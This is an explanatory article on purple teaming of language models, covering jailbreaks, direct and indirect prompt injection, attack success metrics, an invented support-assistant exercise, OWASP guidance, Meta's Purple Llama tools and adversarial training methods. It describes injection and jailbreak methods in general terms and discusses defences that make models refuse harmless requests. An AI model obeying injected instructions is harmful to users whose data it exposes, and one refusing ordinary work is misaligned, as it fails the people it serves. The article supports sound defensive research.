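# Purple teaming of language models: joint attack and defence work, its risk to users, and the publication of attacks

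## What does purple teaming mean for a language model?

Purple teaming is a practice from computer security in which the attackers and defenders of a system work together. A red team attacks the system, with its owner's permission or in a controlled setting, to find its weaknesses. A blue team tries to prevent attacks, detect the ones that get through and repair the damage. In purple teaming, every attack the red team finds is used to improve the defence, and the red team then attacks the improved defence. Since 2023, developers and researchers have used the name for work on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but they have not always meant the same thing by it. The work has also raised disputes over whether it puts users of these models at risk and whether researchers may publish the attacks they find.

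### From war games to security tests

The colours go back to the Cold War. *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (Shoemaker, 2025) describes war games of the 1960s in which consultants and military people connected with the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, spent weekends playing either Blue, the Americans, or Red, which could be the Soviets, the Chinese or a small terrorist cell. They were practising how to de-escalate conflicts that might otherwise end in nuclear war. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna et al., 2024) traces the spread of the method to airport security and computer networks, where the red team tries to break in and the blue team fixes the weaknesses. According to *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, a red team should also demonstrate what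 works for the defenders.

Many red-team exercises keep attackers and defenders apart. The blue team gets no warning and treats the break-in as real. This tests its alertness well, but the defenders find out what they missed only afterwards. In a purple-team exercise, the two teams talk throughout. The red team can repeat an attack while the blue team adjusts its detection software until it detects the attack. However, the exercise loses the element of surprise, and people who work side by side may come to share the same blind spots.

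### What changes when the target is a language model

An attack on a language model can be a paragraph of ordinary English, whereas breaking into a computer network usually takes technical skill. Verma and colleagues sort attacks by the access each one needs. Tampering with a model's training is mostly limited to insiders or states, but anyone can type into the input box, which they therefore call the widest attack surface. Models are also vulnerable because of how they handle text. A conventional program keeps commands and data mostly separate, but He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, start from the observation that language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from the other text they process.

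Results also vary between runs. A model usually samples its words from a set of probabilities, so an attack that failed once may succeed when repeated, and a single trial is weak evidence. In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) ran each of their automated attacks three times on the same 50 harmful requests. One attack succeeded on 69 percent of the requests on average, with a standard deviation of almost 6 percentage points between runs. A tester checking whether a repair has worked therefore has to compare success rates, and a small improvement may be noise.

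Repairing a language model also differs from repairing ordinary software, where a programmer can often find the faulty line and rewrite it. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical parameters that training has set together, so there is no such line to rewrite. Kalin, Noever and Ciolino (2021) write in *Color Teams for Machine Learning Development* that a security patch in machine learning "may look a lot like a new model". Retraining takes computing time and can disturb behaviour that was fine before. Kalin and colleagues warn that performance and defence typically trade off against each other, and they want a review board to consider, as a known risk, any attack that a team cannot fix without missing its performance targets.

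A developer can also change what surrounds the model instead of the model itself. A filter can check the model's input or output. Limiting an assistant's tools can make an attack pointless. For example, an assistant that can read email but not send it cannot forward a private message, whatever text it has just processed. Verma and colleagues conclude that red teams must test the complete application, including its search functions, filters and outside tools, and not only the model. Blue teams must also consider the complete application, since the easiest repair may lie outside the model.

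### The basic terms

Suppose a bakery uses a language model assistant to summarise its incoming email and answer customers' questions. The assistant's developer has added safeguards that should keep the bakery's recipes private.

A **jailbreak** is a user input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. For example, a customer might get the assistant to reveal the sourdough recipe by asking for it as a scene in a play.

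**Prompt injection** is text that overrides the instructions a model has received. In *direct* injection, the user types the text, as when a customer tells the assistant to drop its instructions and answer only in rhyme. In *indirect* injection, the text is in data that the model reads for an honest user, such as a supplier's email with a line telling the assistant to end its summary with the word "banana". The user did not write that line and may never see it.

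A single message can be both a jailbreak and a direct injection, and people often confuse the terms. Willison (2023) pointed out that the responsible use guide Meta released with its safety tools in December 2023 mentioned prompt injection only once, and described it as an attempt to get around content restrictions, which is jailbreaking.

The **attack success rate** is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker's goal is achieved. If 50 emails carry the banana line and 10 summaries end in "banana", the rate is 20 percent. The rate can change greatly depending on whether attempts or tasks are counted. With one of the attacking models that Morasso and colleagues tried, their method broke the target on 97 percent of the harmful requests, but only 437 of the 6,740 candidate prompts in that attacker's pool worked, or about 6.5 percent. The higher figure fits an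 attacker who can keep trying until something works, and the lower one fits a single attempt.

A **static attack** is written in advance and does not change in response to the target, like a fixed set of 50 banana emails. In an **adaptive attack**, the attacker revises the attack in response to the defence or the target's replies. For example, a tester who sees that the assistant has ignored the line rewords it and sends it again. He and colleagues note that "adaptive" has two meanings and propose a term for each. Machine-learning researchers tend to use it for an attacker who knows how the defence works ("defense-adaptive"), and security specialists use it for one who keeps probing and revising ("iterative-adaptive"). An attacker can be both, like the one in He and colleagues' own threat model.

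A **guard model** is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. The bakery's guard model might check each incoming email before the assistant reads it and hold back any that contains instructions for the assistant.

**Adversarial training** is further training of a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) studies a harmless case in which the only forbidden output is the word "purple". (The title refers to this word, not to purple teaming.) The researchers added attack strings to questions that invite the word and trained models to avoid it, using 20 strings for training and another 10 for evaluation. A defence trained on a fixed collection of attacks is static and falls behind as new attacks appear, according to the lay summary of *Safety Alignment of LMs via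 Non-cooperative Games*.

### Why refusing is not enough

The usual response to a jailbreak is to refuse, and in principle that is enough. The user is the attacker and the request itself is harmful, so refusing doesn't hurt any honest user, provided the model has judged the request correctly. Refusal is not enough against indirect prompt injection, because the user is honest and still needs help with a reasonable request.

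He and colleagues make the difference precise for agents, meaning language models that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as email or web search. Two yes-or-no values describe each attacked run. Let *A* equal 1 if the agent has carried out the attacker's task and 0 if it has not, and let *U* equal 1 if it has completed the user's task and 0 if it has not. There are four possible outcomes. For the supplier's email they look like this:

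| | User's task completed (*U* = 1) | User's task not completed (*U* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker's task carried out (*A* = 1)** | A correct summary that ends in "banana" | "Banana" and no summary |
| **Attacker's task not carried out (*A* = 0)** | A correct summary and nothing else | A refusal to process the email |

The attack success rate is the average of *A* over all attacked runs, and the *utility under attack* is the average of *U* over the same runs. In a jailbreak, the user's task and the attacker's task are the same, so the defender needs only *A* = 0. Under indirect injection, the defender needs both *A* = 0 and *U* = 1, and a refusal achieves only *A* = 0.

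An assistant that stops at every suspicious email would have an attack success rate of zero, but its utility under attack would also be zero, and the baker would never learn that the flour is coming on Thursday instead of Tuesday. It would also give attackers a new way to paralyse the bakery's correspondence, by putting a suspicious line into each message. An assistant that completes all of 100 attacked summaries but adds the banana to 5 of them has a worse attack success rate, yet most bakers would prefer it. They would not if the hidden line asked for the bakery's bank details. Both measures are therefore needed, and the right balance between them depends on what an attack could do.

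A third measure, *benign utility*, detects overcaution. It is the share of ordinary, unattacked tasks that a system completes, and it falls when a defence causes the system to reject harmless emails. This can happen because an agent in use has no label showing which emails contain an injection, or where in the text the injection is. Guard models have the same problem. One that blocks the supplier's whole message removes the delivery date along with the banana line. To serve the baker, it would have to remove the banana line and pass on the delivery date, which is much harder than sorting messages into safe and unsafe.

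### How the name reached language models

Kalin and colleagues made an early proposal to organise machine-learning work into colour-coded teams, using an existing colour wheel from information security. A yellow team builds the model, a red team attacks it and a blue team works out defences. Teams with mixed colours pass knowledge between these three: an orange team teaches the builders how attackers operate, a green team works secure designs into the model during development, and a purple team turns the attacks launched on a model into strategies for defending it. One person may belong to several teams. The paper describes a way to organise teams and reports no experiment, and its keywords name image classification, not language models. It already contains the central idea of purple teaming, that each successful attack should lead to a defence. Kalin and colleagues draw development as a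 continuous loop, but they never spell out that the red team should attack the patched model.

The term "purple teaming" reached a wide audience on 7 December 2023, when Meta launched Purple Llama, a collection of free safety tools for developers who build on language models. Meta's *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2023) credits the idea to cybersecurity and calls purple teaming "a collaborative approach to evaluating and mitigating potential risks". That description is broad enough to cover almost any mixture of testing and protection, and others soon applied the term broadly. *Can LLMs be Fooled?* (Abdali, He and colleagues, 2024), a survey of weaknesses in language models, gives as its example of purple teaming a benchmark from Meta's collection that measures how often models write insecure code. Such a benchmark is a test and provides no defence by itself.

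In the same year, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) used the name in a more mechanical sense in *Purple-teaming LLMs with Adversarial Defender Training*, for a training method in which an attacking model and a defending model improve in turn. They combined the two because, they argued, attack and defence researchers tend to work independently. As a result, defences can miss the latest attacks, and attacks may fail to keep up with new defences or may not suit the model that somebody wants to protect.

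The older meaning entered European law in 2025 through the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets rules for simulated attacks on banks and other financial firms. The text reprinted by Springlex (2025) defines purple teaming as "a collaborative testing activity that involves both the testers and the blue team". The regulation concerns people and computer networks, not model training. Its definition of the blue team requires that the defenders not know about the test, so the joint activity can presumably start only when somebody tells them.

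By 2026, language model researchers were using the term "purple teaming" mainly for training methods. Purple teaming, as He and colleagues define it, pairs red teaming with blue teaming, where the blue half "takes the form of adversarial training". Morasso and colleagues use the term for methods that alternate between generating attacks and training for safety, and they apply it retrospectively to Zhou and colleagues' method and to MART, from 2023.

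A good deal of purple teaming research goes by other names, so searching the literature for "purple" alone will miss it. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes a game in which a single model alternates between attacker and defender. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a similar scheme that rewards an attacker for causing failures and a defender for both resisting the attack and completing its original task, as in the bakery example. Both papers call this self-play.

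### Three senses and a test for the name

Sources therefore use "purple teaming" for three different things. It can mean a *joint exercise*, in which people from the attacking and defending sides work together, as in the European regulation. It can also mean a *toolkit* that packages attack tests with defences, such as Purple Llama, or a *training loop*, in which software generates attacks and the defending model learns from them. Evidence that one of these works is not evidence that the others do, because they produce different results. A joint exercise may lead to a new rule about which tools an assistant can use, which no training loop would produce, while a training loop can work through thousands of attacks that no group of people would have time to write.

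Work should count as purple teaming if its findings change the defence and a person or an automated system then attacks the changed defence. If the defence stays the same, the work is just red teaming that the defenders observe. The new attack is needed to find out whether the change has helped.

A joint exercise can meet the legal definition and still fail this test, for example if two teams work together and write an excellent report but leave the system unchanged. Whether a toolkit passes depends on how a developer uses it. A developer who runs the attack tests, tightens the filter because of the results and attacks the system again is purple teaming, but one who just installs the filter and publishes a test score is not. By the same reasoning, the benchmark that Abdali and colleagues cite is at most a tool for purple teaming.

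Training loops have the best claim to be called purple teaming, though not every kind of adversarial training qualifies. He and colleagues mention earlier defences whose developers trained models on injections built from templates or written by hand. These defences fail the first half of the test because the training examples do not come from attacks that a red team found against the model in question. He and colleagues also describe two uses for the same attack software. In a pure evaluation, researchers train an attacking model, discard the attacks it produced during training and report how well the finished attacker performs. In purple teaming, they keep every successful attack from the whole course of training so that the defender can learn from them. Morasso and colleagues meet both conditions because they trained models on the attacks their method had found and then attacked the trained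 models with the same method.

The second half of the test, attacking the changed defence, is the easier one to appear to satisfy. Verma and colleagues compare ordinary evaluation to running a program's existing tests, and red teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them. Sending last month's 50 banana emails to the retrained assistant is ordinary evaluation. This is useful because old faults can return, but the assistant may have learned those 50 emails and little else. Attacking the changed defence requires a new search, by people or by software, for an email that the training did not include.

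## How do people and toolkits carry out a purple-team exercise?

No single standard prescribes how to run a purple-team exercise on a language model, but a workable order is easy to state. The teams agree on the scope, list what the system can read and do, attack it, check what the defences caught, repair the weaknesses, replay the old attacks and then attack afresh. OWASP's *AI security testing* has a similar sequence, from objectives and scope to a retest of the fixes. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit foundation that publishes security guides.)

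The following example and its figures are invented. An online furniture shop has a support assistant that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays refunds of up to £50.

### Before the first attack

The teams begin by deciding which harms matter. The furniture shop might worry that the assistant will give one customer's address to another or pay a refund that isn't owed. It may decide to leave rude limericks out of scope, even though they would be embarrassing. A team short of ideas can start from OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language model applications, in which prompt injection ranked first again in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), practitioners' votes made up 75 percent of the ranking and data on 6,639 real incidents made up the other 25 percent. Few recorded incidents involved prompt injection. OWASP attributes this to companies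 working hard to block it, but the count could also be low because the risk is smaller than practitioners think.

The manager responsible for the assistant has to take part in this first step, because somebody must have the authority to accept a risk or pay for a repair. The red team needs to know which test accounts it may use, which systems it must leave alone and whom to call if something breaks. The blue team needs to know the dates so that it doesn't treat the test as an emergency or dismiss a real attack that week as part of the test. Somebody should also represent the customers, because the result will affect them.

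Next, the engineers tell the red team what data the assistant can read, which tools it can use and which filters it has. Without this briefing, the attackers would have to work out such details themselves, for example by inferring the model family from the way the system refuses unsafe requests, a technique that the security company NeuralTrust (2026) mentions. The briefing saves time, but a full one can steer testers towards the weaknesses that the engineers already have in mind. To avoid this, one tester can start without it.

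### Attack, check and repair

A guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) puts tests of individual prompts before tests of the whole system. The furniture shop's testers might first see whether they can talk the model into promising a refund, and then whether the complete assistant pays it. Software can do some of the routine work. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) introduces garak, NVIDIA's open-source scanner for vulnerabilities in language models. For each attack, the red team should record the exact text, the time, the version of the assistant and the number of attempts. The blue team will struggle to find the attack in its logs without the time, and nobody can calculate a success rate without the number of attempts.

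The blue team then checks whether its defences prevented each attack and whether they detected it. The assistant may refuse to reveal a customer's address but not alert staff, so the attacker can keep trying. It may also pay a false refund but trigger an alert, so staff can still cancel the payment. The attack success rate measures only prevention, so the results need a separate column for detection.

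Both teams need to see the same results at this point, but the handover often goes wrong, according to a contributed article in The Hacker News (2026) about purple teaming in ordinary computer networks. Teams send reports as PDFs, wait for tickets to be approved and rewrite attack scripts by hand so that the blue team can use them. The writer, an engineer at the security company Picus, claims that almost nobody runs purple teaming as a real loop. She cites no survey to support this, and the article promotes automated purple teaming at an event featuring her company, but the handover problems she describes are plausible.

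For the repair, the leaders of OWASP's Top 10 project, quoted by Help Net Security, advise developers to build a system in which, "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks", rather than aim for a model that nobody can fool. At the furniture shop, an employee could approve every refund before the assistant pays it. This works however cleverly the attacker words the message, but it takes staff time. A filter that blocks suspicious messages takes less staff time but works only if it detects the attack.

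The engineers need the full text of the successful attacks to choose between these repairs. The manager needs to know what risk will remain. If the engineers choose the filter, customer service staff should know what it might block, since they will get the complaints.

### Replaying old attacks and finding new ones

Suppose the red team tries 200 attacks on the furniture shop's assistant and 30 succeed, or 15 percent. The blue team studies those 30 and installs a filter. When the attacks are replayed, the filter stops 27 of the 30, leaving 3 of the original 200, which suggests a success rate of 1.5 percent. The red team then learns how the filter works and writes 200 new attacks aimed at it. Eighteen of them succeed, or 9 percent, which is six times the replay rate.

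The replay figure is misleading because the blue team had already seen those 30 attacks when it built the filter. Blocking them again shows only that the filter works on known examples, whereas the new attacks simulate an adaptive attacker.

Luck also makes the filter look more effective in the replay than it is. The red team chose the 30 attacks because they had worked once, and a model's answers vary from run to run. If each attack had a 70 percent chance of working on each try, about 9 of the 30 would fail the second time even without a filter. The team can check for this by also replaying the 30 attacks against the old, unfiltered assistant. It should also rerun the 170 attacks that failed at first, because the 1.5 percent figure is right only if all of them fail again.

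The gap between 1.5 and 9 percent matters even more when an attacker keeps trying. Someone who sends ten different messages, each with an independent 1.5 percent chance of working, succeeds at least once about 14 percent of the time. With a 9 percent chance per message, this rises to about 61 percent.

With only 200 attacks in each round, a 95 percent confidence interval for the fall from 15 to 9 percent in the fresh test runs from just below zero to about 12 percentage points, so the filter may have helped a lot or hardly at all. The attacks also differ between the two rounds, so the team could isolate the filter's effect by running the fresh attacks against the assistant with and without the filter. A better red team can also raise the success rate when the system has not got worse. Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) similarly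 warns that a higher count of harmful outputs may only reflect wider testing.

Replaying known attacks is still worthwhile, because a model's failure to resist them is clear evidence of a problem. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), an announcement by a security research nonprofit, describes tests that combine more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques. FAR.AI treats resistance to such attacks as a minimum standard, and meeting it does not make a model secure. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) reports similar advice from OWASP on hiring outside testers. OWASP considers it a warning sign when vendors sell stock jailbreak collections as original work, and a good sign when they run custom tests that produce new findings.

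### Who pays for the filter?

The filter also blocks honest customers. Before the filter was added, the assistant wrongly blocked 0.5 percent of 10,000 requests a day, or 50. It now wrongly blocks 2 percent, or 200, so another 150 requests a day go unanswered. A customer who pastes in a suspicious email to ask whether the shop sent it may look just like an attacker.

These customers bear most of the harm, although they took no part in the exercise and the attack success rate does not include them. Customer service staff have more work when people phone instead, while the manager who approved the filter sees a better security figure.

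Whether the filter is worth using depends on how often people attack the assistant and what they can achieve. If there are 10 real attacks a day and the filter cuts their success rate from 15 to 9 percent, it prevents 0.6 successful attacks a day and wrongly blocks 250 extra requests for each one. This may be acceptable if each attack would expose somebody's home address, but not if it would only produce the sofa limerick. Having an employee approve refunds might protect the shop's money with less trouble for everyone.

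Some public benchmarks now measure both kinds of error. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless counterpart and gives each model one score for risky answers and another for refusing harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. These scores help a buyer compare models, but they do not measure how many of the furniture shop's own customers a filter will block. To estimate this, the blue team has to run the filter on a sample of ordinary messages before switching it on. Training the model further can also make it refuse harmless requests.

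### The OWASP manual

Current guidance covers most of these steps but gives defenders a smaller role than a joint exercise would. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (20 October 2026) has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. Persistence here means that a successful attack outlasts the conversation, for example by corrupting the assistant's memory.

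NeuralTrust, which contributed to the manual and has one of its own jailbreak techniques in the appendix, described the public draft in July. According to its account, in the last phase the testers give the blue team something that helps to detect each confirmed attack, such as a monitoring rule. Successful attacks also become regression tests, which run automatically when developers change the software. The draft's measures include the false-positive rate, which would reveal the 150 blocked customers, and pass@k, which usually means the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts.

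The manual's stated aims include integration with defensive operations, but the attackers carry out most of the phases. In the draft, they hand over to the blue team at the end, whereas the defenders in a purple-team exercise would already be working during the exploitation phase.

The list of phases also ends with remediation. Regression tests replay known attacks, but no phase is meant for trying new attacks on the repaired system. A team that followed the eight phases once could therefore finish with the furniture shop's 1.5 percent and never discover the 9 percent. It can avoid this by returning to the exploitation phase to attack the repaired system.

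Another OWASP publication comes closer to joint work. In March, OWASP (2026) announced a classification of red-teaming methods for AI agents that combines "coordinated adversarial testing, defensive validation and continuous feedback loops". This is purple teaming under another name, as long as the feedback leads to new attacks as well as new defences.

### Purple Llama as a paired toolkit

A toolkit provides software for some steps of the procedure that a manual describes. Meta's Purple Llama launched with CyberSecEval, a set of benchmarks for cybersecurity risks, as its offensive half and Llama Guard, a guard model, as its defensive half. It also included a guide to responsible use.

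CyberSecEval originally measured how often a model suggests insecure code and how often it helps with a cyberattack when asked. Meta's *Llama Protections* explains that the tests follow two industry catalogues, one of software weaknesses and one of attack methods. Willison's *Announcing Purple Llama* describes Llama Guard as a version of Meta's Llama 2 model with extra training to spot toxic content in what users type or what a model answers. A developer could use it to check both an assistant's inputs and its outputs, which would follow Meta's advice to check all inputs and outputs against guidelines that suit the application.

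The two halves did not fit together very well. If CyberSecEval showed that a model wrote insecure code, a filter for toxic content would not fix the problem. An analyst whom VentureBeat interviewed called the collection "a good first step" but wanted a lot more.

Willison objected more fundamentally that neither of CyberSecEval's subjects was anywhere near as important as reducing prompt injection. He noted that the launch documents mentioned prompt injection only once and got it wrong, and he suspected that Meta's researchers, like everyone else, had no idea how to fix it.

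Meta added tests for prompt injection in later releases of CyberSecEval. The current version tests whether a model can recognise which part of its input is untrusted, and how well it resists common injections in text and images. Version 2 introduced harmless questions that look suspicious, to measure how often a model wrongly refuses them. Version 3 covered phishing conversations and autonomous cyberattacks, and version 4 also measures defensive skills, such as repairing vulnerable software and analysing security incidents.

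For defence, Meta released LlamaFirewall in April 2025 along with updates to the older tools (The Hacker News, 2025). The new Llama Guard 4 handles images as well as text, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Releases Llama AI Open Source Protection Tools*. *Cybersecurity for Agents* lists LlamaFirewall's three parts: Prompt Guard 2 blocks jailbreaks and prompt injections, AlignmentCheck looks for signs that an attacker has hijacked an agent's goal, and CodeShield finds insecure code. The insecure-code benchmark had no defence like CodeShield at the launch.

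These releases address part of Willison's criticism. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* now correctly defines prompt injection as an exploit that relies on mixing untrusted data into what the model reads. The tool also detects injections, but detecting them doesn't fix the problem. Meta trained it on a large collection of known attacks, so it may have the same trouble with new ones as the furniture shop's filter. It reads at most 512 tokens at a time (a few hundred English words) and labels each piece as benign or malicious, so it could not remove only the banana line from a short email to the bakery.

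Purple Llama's tools were still available in 2026, but Meta had partly moved on to newer models. CyberSecEval 4 was the latest version on Meta's protections page. Meta's developer site still documented Prompt Guard 2 for the Llama 3 and Llama 4 models, next to links for the Muse models. Prompt Guard 2 is still usable despite its age, since it takes plain text as input and could check messages for another company's model. However, it was released in April 2025, so its training data cannot include attacks invented since. Meta recommends training it further on data from the developer's own application, and the attacks from a purple-team exercise would be good data for this.

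### What happens inside organisations

Real exercises are less orderly than a list of steps suggests. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming of generative AI or worked closely with it. The participants included technology company employees, outside contractors and university researchers, and more than half had under a year of red-teaming experience. The researchers found them through social networks, professional platforms and referrals from other participants. The first two interviews helped refine the questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. Two researchers then labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes.

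In several organisations, the same people or units did both red and blue work. One safety researcher described a working day of collecting information on threats, simulating attacks, analysing the results and sending suggested improvements to other departments. An engineer at a fashion app said that her team divided up the attacks each day and then worked out where and how to fix the problems. Combining the roles avoids the handover problem, but neither person described attacking the system again after the repair, which purple teaming requires in the sense used here.

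Working closely with the defenders also had disadvantages. One participant said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines and become less creative. Another recalled that a manager told the testers to skip any attack described online, because the engineers would already have fixed it. The manager was right to want new ideas, but someone should have replayed the old attacks to check whether the engineers had fixed them.

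Some bosses did not want the red team to succeed. Red teaming often began only after the software was finished, when a serious finding could delay the release. On the fifth day of one test, a contractor's boss hinted that "we needed to let the blue team win" to avoid trouble later. In a government project, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of seventeen senior engineers. A low attack success rate may therefore result more from management pressure or unequal teams than from the model's resistance to attack. It is important to agree before the first attack who can stop the test and who will see the results.

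Ren and colleagues also found that red teamers rarely consulted users about possible harms. Interviewees gave vague and varied answers about whom the testing was meant to protect, from teenagers to the customers of one shopping platform. Among the exceptions, one company recruited particularly aggressive users to join its red team, and the makers of an AI therapy service arranged for a counsellor to support test users who showed signs of distress.

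The study cannot show how common any of this is, because it covers a small group in one country, some participants recruited others, and the researchers relied on what participants told them. It does show that blurred roles and pressure to go easy on the defenders occur in practice, and listing the right phases in a manual cannot prevent them.

Bringing in outside experts may widen the range of attacks. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents a Microsoft programme that works with universities, researchers and regional experts. Some platforms also open their tests to the public. However, experts do not always know what users will experience. Psychologists advised the therapy service, but its users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI gave them standard psychological questionnaires. The furniture shop could start more simply by having an employee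 read a sample of the blocked messages every week, since the customers have already written down what they wanted.

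## Does training attack and defence together make a model safer?

The furniture shop's red team wrote 200 attacks in each round. An attacker model can write thousands, and a developer can train the assistant itself on the ones that work instead of putting a filter in front of it. In most published experiments, this makes the model harder to attack. The size of the improvement depends on how varied the training attacks are and on who attacks the model afterwards. Some of the trained models also became much worse at their ordinary work.

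### The training loop and its reward

In an automated loop, an attacker model writes attacks and software tries each one on the target model. The developer adds the successful attacks to a training set and trains the target to resist them. Members of the public can also supply attacks, but a developer can use an attacker model against a particular target and leave it running overnight.

PIPETTE, the method of He and colleagues, applies this loop to indirect prompt injection. Each entry in its training set contains a user's task, an attacker's task and the injected text that got the agent to carry out the attacker's task. Developers commonly train on such entries in two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer records what the agent does with a clean email and trains it to do the same when the email contains an injection. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent tries the task, software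 scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The score, or reward, for the defender uses the two values from the bakery example. *U* is 1 if the agent completes the user's task, and *A* is 1 if it carries out the attacker's task. The reward is

*r* = *U* × (1 − *A*)

| What the assistant does with the supplier's email | *U* | *A* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a correct summary and nothing else | 1 | 0 | 1 |
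| Writes a correct summary that ends in "banana" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Writes "banana" and no summary | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Refuses to process the email | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A refusal avoids the banana but makes *U* 0, so the product is also 0. An assistant that refused all 100 attacked emails would earn nothing, while one that completed all 100 summaries but added the banana to 5 would earn 95 points. If the reward were only 1 − *A*, refusing would earn 100 points and completing the summaries would earn 95, so training would push the assistant towards refusing everything. For emails without an injection, the reward is *U*, so refusing those earns nothing either.

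However, the reward is zero for both a refusal and a lone "banana", although they need different corrections. PIPETTE's reinforcement learning method compares several attempts at the same task. If the assistant tries one email six times and two attempts score 1, the average is 1/3 and the standard deviation is 0.47. Each good attempt then gets a learning signal of (1 − 1/3) / 0.47, or about +1.4, and each bad attempt gets about −0.7, whether it was a refusal or a "banana". If all six attempts fail, every signal is zero and the assistant learns nothing from that email.

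### Taking turns

PAD, a 2024 method from Zhou and colleagues, works in rounds. It starts from a single chat model, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, and adds one small set of parameters for attacking and another for defending. The attacker receives a starting point on a topic such as insults or discrimination and has three turns of conversation to draw an unsafe answer from the defender. A separate judge model labels each answer as safe or unsafe, with an explanation.

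Both sides then train on these conversations. The attacker learns to prefer prompts that worked over prompts that failed. The defender learns to reproduce the judge's labels and explanations, so it learns to recognise unsafe answers rather than copy safe ones. This also made its own answers safer. After each update, the attacker and defender generate new conversations.

Zhou and colleagues updated the attacker twice and the defender three times, then tested versions of the attacker against versions of the defender on 56 prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the attacker got at least one unsafe answer in three attempts of three turns each.

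| Defender | Original attacker | Attacker after one update | Attacker after two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.6 | 53.6 | 89.3 |
| After one update | 19.6 | 53.6 | 85.7 |
| After two updates | 15.7 | 33.9 | 66.1 |
| After three updates | 8.9 | 32.1 | 60.7 |

The defender ended up safer against any given attacker than it was at the start, but the attacker improved faster. The final defender lost to the strongest attacker on 60.7 percent of the prompts, about three times as often as the original model lost to the original attacker. Someone who saw only this comparison might conclude that training had made the model less safe.

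The results may still overstate the final defender's safety, because its training included attacks from the strongest attacker in the table and Zhou and colleagues did not train a third attacker against it. Its advantage over the original model also shrank during a conversation, with the strongest attacker's success 41 percentage points lower in the first turn but only 29 points lower by the third.

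Zhou and colleagues got worse results when they instead trained the model on a fixed set of standard answers from ChatGPT. The strongest attacker then succeeded on 92.9 percent of the prompts, slightly more than against the original model. Asking the original model to criticise and revise each of its answers was much simpler than PAD's training and worked better. It reduced the strongest attacker's success rate to 41.1 percent without any training, and combining it with the final defender reduced the rate to 33.9 percent. However, this extra step uses computing time for every answer, whereas training is done once.

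How much a round of training helps also depends on the model, as Morasso and colleagues found when they attacked their three retrained models. Their method broke IBM's Granite model on every harmful request before training and on 34 to 76 percent afterwards, depending on the setting. For a Llama model, the success rate fell by at most 3 percentage points, although the attacker needed two to four times as many queries. That would deter an attacker who pays per query, but not one with plenty of time and money.

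### Both sides learning at once

When attacker and defender take turns training, each trains against an opponent that has stopped changing. This can lead the attacker to rely heavily on one tactic. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, one tactic from a list of 35 accounted for 86.3 percent of the attacks by an attacker trained against a fixed defender. When attacker and defender trained together, no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent, presumably because the defender kept learning to resist whichever one the attacker was using most.

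Their method, Self-RedTeam, uses one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a starting prompt, the defender answers it, and a judge model scores the result. Half of the starting prompts are harmless. The attacker tries to make these look dangerous and wins if the defender refuses. A defender that refuses everything therefore loses on half of the prompts, so the harmless prompts serve the same purpose as *U* in PIPETTE's reward.

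The researchers treat the contest as a *zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and prove a safety guarantee for it. Suppose the judge scores answers from −1 to 1, with unsafe answers below 0 and a plain refusal at 0, and the players have reached a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The defender could always refuse and score 0, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least 0. No prompt can push the score below that average, because the attacker would then gain by switching to it. Every prompt therefore gets an answer that scores at least 0, which counts as safe.

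The proof is valid, but "safe" in it means rated safe by the judge model, which can be wrong. The proof also assumes that the attacker can find any prompt that would help it, which no real attacker model can do. The researchers say that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice, and their training adds rewards, such as one for correct formatting, that are not part of the game in the theorem.

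On adversarial harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, the original Qwen2.5-14B model gave harmful answers 74.2 percent of the time. Self-play cut this to 27.2 percent, while training only the defender on fixed attacks cut it to 51.4 percent. But self-play also made the model worse at ordinary conversation. Its win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 36.9 to 21.0 percent. The reward covers harm and refusal but not the quality of the answer, so a dull, harmless reply can receive the full reward.

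The researchers repaired this by mixing in ordinary training examples, which raised the win rate to 38.1 percent. The rate of harmful answers also rose, from 27.2 to 37.2 percent. This was still half the original rate, but it meant losing about a fifth of the safety gain. On Llama-3.1-8B, even the mixed training left the win rate about 3 points below the original.

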